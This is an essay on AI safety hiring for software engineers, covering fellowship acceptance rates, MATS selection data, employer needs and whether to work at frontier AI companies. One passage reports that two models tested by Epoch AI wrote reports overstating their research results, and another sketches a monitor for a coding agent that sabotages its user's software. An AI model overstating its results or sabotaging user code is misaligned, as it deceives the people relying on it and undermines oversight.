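Jones's pull request is also more useful as an exercise than as a test. MATS Research recommends that training programmes let people contribute to large shared codebases so that they learn to navigate them. Engineers outside a programme can contribute to an open-source library instead. An accepted pull request is public and has been reviewed by people who know the code, so it is better evidence of skill than a private project, even if an AI agent helped to write it.

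The other half of Jones's test has barely changed. Google DeepMind's team wants people who believe that artificial general intelligence might come soon and that it could threaten humanity's existence. Farquhar and Shah advise applicants whose past jobs don't show this concern to explain why they want to switch.

Contacting hiring managers early is harder than it used to be. Olsson recommended emailing managers for advice when OpenAI's safety team had about six people, but Farquhar and Shah ask people not to email them individually because they get too many messages to answer. Instead, they encourage applicants to include a note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want the job, and they promise that a person will read it. 80,000 Hours still suggests getting feedback on which papers to reproduce before spending more than about 100 hours on them, though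 many engineers will have to get it from someone other than the hiring manager.

The most outdated part of Olsson's advice is that beginners needn't do anything original. It still makes sense for the first few weeks, when the aim is to learn how experiments go wrong. But Anthropic asks for some experience of empirical AI research in its alignment posting, and replicating a paper gives an employer little evidence of research taste. An engineer who reproduces a result and then uses the code to investigate a question the paper left open provides better evidence, especially if they publish a short account of why they chose that question and what they found.

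## Does the advice still hold in late 2026?

80,000 Hours still tells strong software engineers that they could apply for empirical research jobs now. In the same guide, it warns that these jobs are hard to get because the field is short of managers, and that some people will need several years to build their skills. In 2021, Jones described employers who couldn't find enough great engineers. Since then, thousands of people have tried to enter the field, and AI models have become good at much of the work that Jones wanted engineers for.

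### Many applicants, few supervisors

Researchers now usually enter the field through a fellowship, in which they spend a few months on a project with a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing about hiring up to late April, reports that many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026, about seven or eight times 80,000 Hours' estimate of the whole technical field in 2022.

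The 3% figure comes from the reviewer's own research, which was unpublished at the time, so outsiders couldn't check it. It is also a rate per application, and people can apply to several programmes. Someone who made ten independent applications, each with a 3% chance, would have a 26% chance of at least one place. The applications aren't independent, because the programmes look for similar people, so strong candidates will do better than this and most others worse.

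*MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the MATS fellowship's summer 2026 programme and about 120 got offers, or between 5% and 6%. A language model screened and scored the applications, then mentors chose from the top 600 or so. For empirical research, research skills made up 50% of the total score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. General software engineering made up less than a third of the technical part, or about a tenth of the total. Applicants could lose up to 40% of their research score if their experience was far from the mentors' subjects.

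A strong software engineer with no research record starts well behind on this scale. Mentors make the final decision, so engineers can improve their chances by choosing mentors who value their skills. Mentors working on AI control and model oversight valued software engineering and soft skills, while those studying the internals of models favoured mathematics and research skills.

MATS also checked whether its selection methods work. On CodeSignal, a timed programming test, a random successful applicant outscored a random unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. But among admitted fellows, test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Programming ability may still matter. Mentors rated only admitted fellows, most of whom had probably done well on the test, which makes any correlation harder to see. An applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal across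 cohorts, which is a disadvantage for engineers who have never published.

Even so, everything in the application together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone would be bad at the work, so it makes sense to apply more than once.

After a fellowship, the main obstacle is the shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations often can't take on more people even when they have the money. In 23 interviews in late 2025, MATS Research found that employers responded by hiring people who needed little supervision. They relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's word, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or publications.

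This weakens the case for a PhD as a credential, but PhD students can still have an advantage over engineers. A student whose supervisor is known in AI safety can get a reference that employers trust, while an engineer at an ordinary software company usually can't, however good their manager thinks they are. A fellowship is one way to get such a reference. In a 2025 survey of former MATS fellows, 21 people named a mentor's reference as a benefit and 24 named professional connections, compared with 32 who named better research or technical skills. Successful fellows were more likely to answer, and MATS Research has an interest in showing that employers value fellowships.

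### What employers wanted in 2024 and 2025

MATS had done a similar study in early 2024. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people and sorted researchers into three types. Connectors use theory and experiments to develop new research directions. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Amplifiers can do the research, but are most useful for managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

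A research engineer who helps design experiments is closest to an Iterator, the type most organisations wanted. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to clear it. They also required very strong software development skills, because the companies' codebases are so large. Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Few organisations wanted Connectors, since most small ones already had a founder with a research vision and needed people to carry it out. yams and colleagues noted that an Iterator hired from outside AI safety could need six months or more of training, much longer than Ziegler's six weeks.

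In late 2025, technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but most of the people MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. It is unclear how much weight this forecast deserves. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs conflicted, and MATS Research told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the earlier study held up. Both studies summarise anonymous interviews, so they are better evidence of what employers wanted at the time than of what they will want later.

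No reliable figure seems to be available for the share of safety researchers who lack a PhD. The closest comes from MATS, which reported that 13% of its summer 2023 fellows had a PhD and another 10% were in a PhD programme, so more than three-quarters neither had a PhD nor were studying for one. These are self-reported figures from one programme three years ago, and they don't show which fellows later got safety jobs.

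Anthropic tells applicants to its four-month fellowship that they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. Anthropic gives no breakdown by degree, so a large majority of those hired may have had PhDs. Still, this fellowship fairly often leads to a job at a frontier company for people who get in.

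Some kinds of work have less competition. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as particularly hard to find, and they don't have to be great researchers themselves. It also cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, though very few programmes train people for security work in AI. An engineer with a background in security or managing technical teams may therefore do better applying for those jobs than competing for a general research fellowship.

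### If AI can write the code

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", it measured how long skilled people need for tasks that a model can succeed at 50% of the time. That figure was about an hour in March 2025. It is now up to 27 hours for public models, on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

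Models did much worse when Epoch AI, a research group, asked them to come up with the idea themselves. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch had two models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task. This is only one research problem, but the overstated reports are a reason to keep someone on a project who can tell whether an experiment worked.

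MATS Research's interviewees expected demand for junior people who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. They thought research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems would matter more. Some teams at frontier companies said their processes had already "completely changed" in three years. METR's results make the early end of the two-to-five-year forecast, around the end of 2027, look more likely than the late end.

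Shah described a rather different need in December 2025, when Wiblin asked which roles were hardest to fill on Google DeepMind's safety team. The hard part was putting the team's many ideas into the product, so over the previous year or two the team had come to need more software engineering relative to machine learning research. Shah still wanted people who would do the obvious thing and get it working. Research taste still mattered, because someone has to build a good test of whether a safety measure works and avoid tuning the measure to pass it.

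Anthropic's Residency seems to fit both accounts. In *Anthropic Residency*, Anthropic (2026) invited professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a rank above senior at many technology companies) to spend six weeks to six months on AI safety research. Applications closed on 22 November. Residents don't need a machine learning background, and the pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Yet Anthropic says the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most in AI research.

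Jones wanted engineers for their skill with code, but the Residency is for people who have already led ambitious technical work, on the assumption that their judgement will carry over once they learn the subject. It may, but deciding which experiment would reveal a dangerous fault in a model is different from deciding what a software company should build. Anthropic reduces the difficulty by giving residents a mentor and problems that its researchers have outlined.

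These accounts are compatible because they concern different parts of the work. Suppose a safety team wants a monitor that catches a coding agent sabotaging its user's software. First, someone has to decide whether the monitor is worth building and what sabotage would look like. Epoch AI's result suggests that models are still poor at finding good research ideas, and Anthropic wants senior people partly for this kind of judgement. Next, someone has to write the monitor and the code that tests it, which is closest to the work METR found models doing well. Finally, someone has to get the monitor running in the real product without slowing it down or blocking harmless requests, which is the step Shah needed engineers for.

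Shah's remarks are also a year old. METR found that the length of tasks that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Agents can probably now do some of the product work Shah had in mind. People are still needed, since Farquhar and Shah still expected in July 2026 to spend a growing share of the team's effort on putting research into practice.

Junior engineers whose main strength is writing code to someone else's specification have the most to lose. Agents can do more of that work each month, and few senior people are available to teach juniors anything else. Experienced engineers are in a stronger position because they need less supervision and are better at spotting an agent's bad code. The advice that a PhD is unnecessary still applies to them, but the claim that strong programming is enough has become much weaker.

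### Should engineers work at frontier AI companies?

The production work that Shah described exists almost entirely inside frontier companies. In the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, argued that these companies' safety efforts are not doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He thought these efforts sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

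Bengio accepted that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. He says in the letter that LawZero needs people like those he is asking to leave. The Canadian and German governments had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

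Shah, who heads a company safety team and so has a similar stake, told Wiblin that such teams probably have the most influence on what is done technically to make AI systems safe. A company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah therefore advised outsiders to treat it as apathetic rather than hostile, and to spell out exactly what it should do and why this won't harm the rest of the product. Insiders can do this more easily because they know the other constraints.

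Shah and Bengio disagree mainly about how dangerous the companies' current course is. Shah thinks it is plausible that AI systems will end up with catastrophically bad goals, but he doesn't expect this by default, and he thinks safety research will largely keep up as AI improves. On that view, many small improvements to each model could be enough. Bengio thinks the companies are racing towards systems they can't control, and that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. On his view, making the next model a little safer may mostly help the company release it. The two could therefore agree about what an engineer would achieve at Google DeepMind and still disagree about whether the engineer should take the job.

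80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some safety and security jobs are among the best ways to reduce risk from AI, even at a company that makes things worse overall. But it thinks the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI development, and it advises people to avoid them unless they have great trust in the company's leadership. Even safety research can speed up development. For example, training models from human feedback made them easier to control but also more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance.

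This is a serious problem for an engineer who plans to join a company in a non-safety job and transfer to safety later. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. It advises employees to notice when their work changes, keep friends outside the company and be financially ready to quit. Being ready to quit is harder when the pay rewards people for staying. 80,000 Hours thanks Shah for feedback on the article, so its advice isn't entirely independent of him.

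*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, November 2026) argues that refusing an alignment job achieves nothing, because someone just as good will take it and won't care about existential risk. Neither claim about the replacement is convincing. 80,000 Hours points out that a job offer is some evidence that a person would do the work better than the next candidate. Google DeepMind's safety team asks for people who take the threat to humanity seriously, so its next choice would probably care too. But if the person with the offer is better, they will do more good in a job that reduces risk and more harm in one that increases it, so an engineer still has to judge the particular job.

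People who decide against working at the AI companies can work elsewhere. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and planned to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton doubted there would be enough political will to restrain the companies while outsiders couldn't see what they were doing, and wanted to show that independent checks are possible.

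Governments also employ technical staff, notably at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though they pay less than the companies. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead governance work at OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*. 80,000 Hours suggests the nonprofits Apollo Research, FAR AI, Redwood Research and METR.

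Work at these organisations can still change what the companies do. When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named Redwood's work on AI control and said he expected DeepMind to rely on control arguments in the medium term to show that its Gemini models are safe to use inside the company. But an engineer who wants only to build software may find fewer openings at the smallest organisations. In 2024, those with fewer than ten staff told yams and colleagues that they wanted Iterators more than machine learning engineers.
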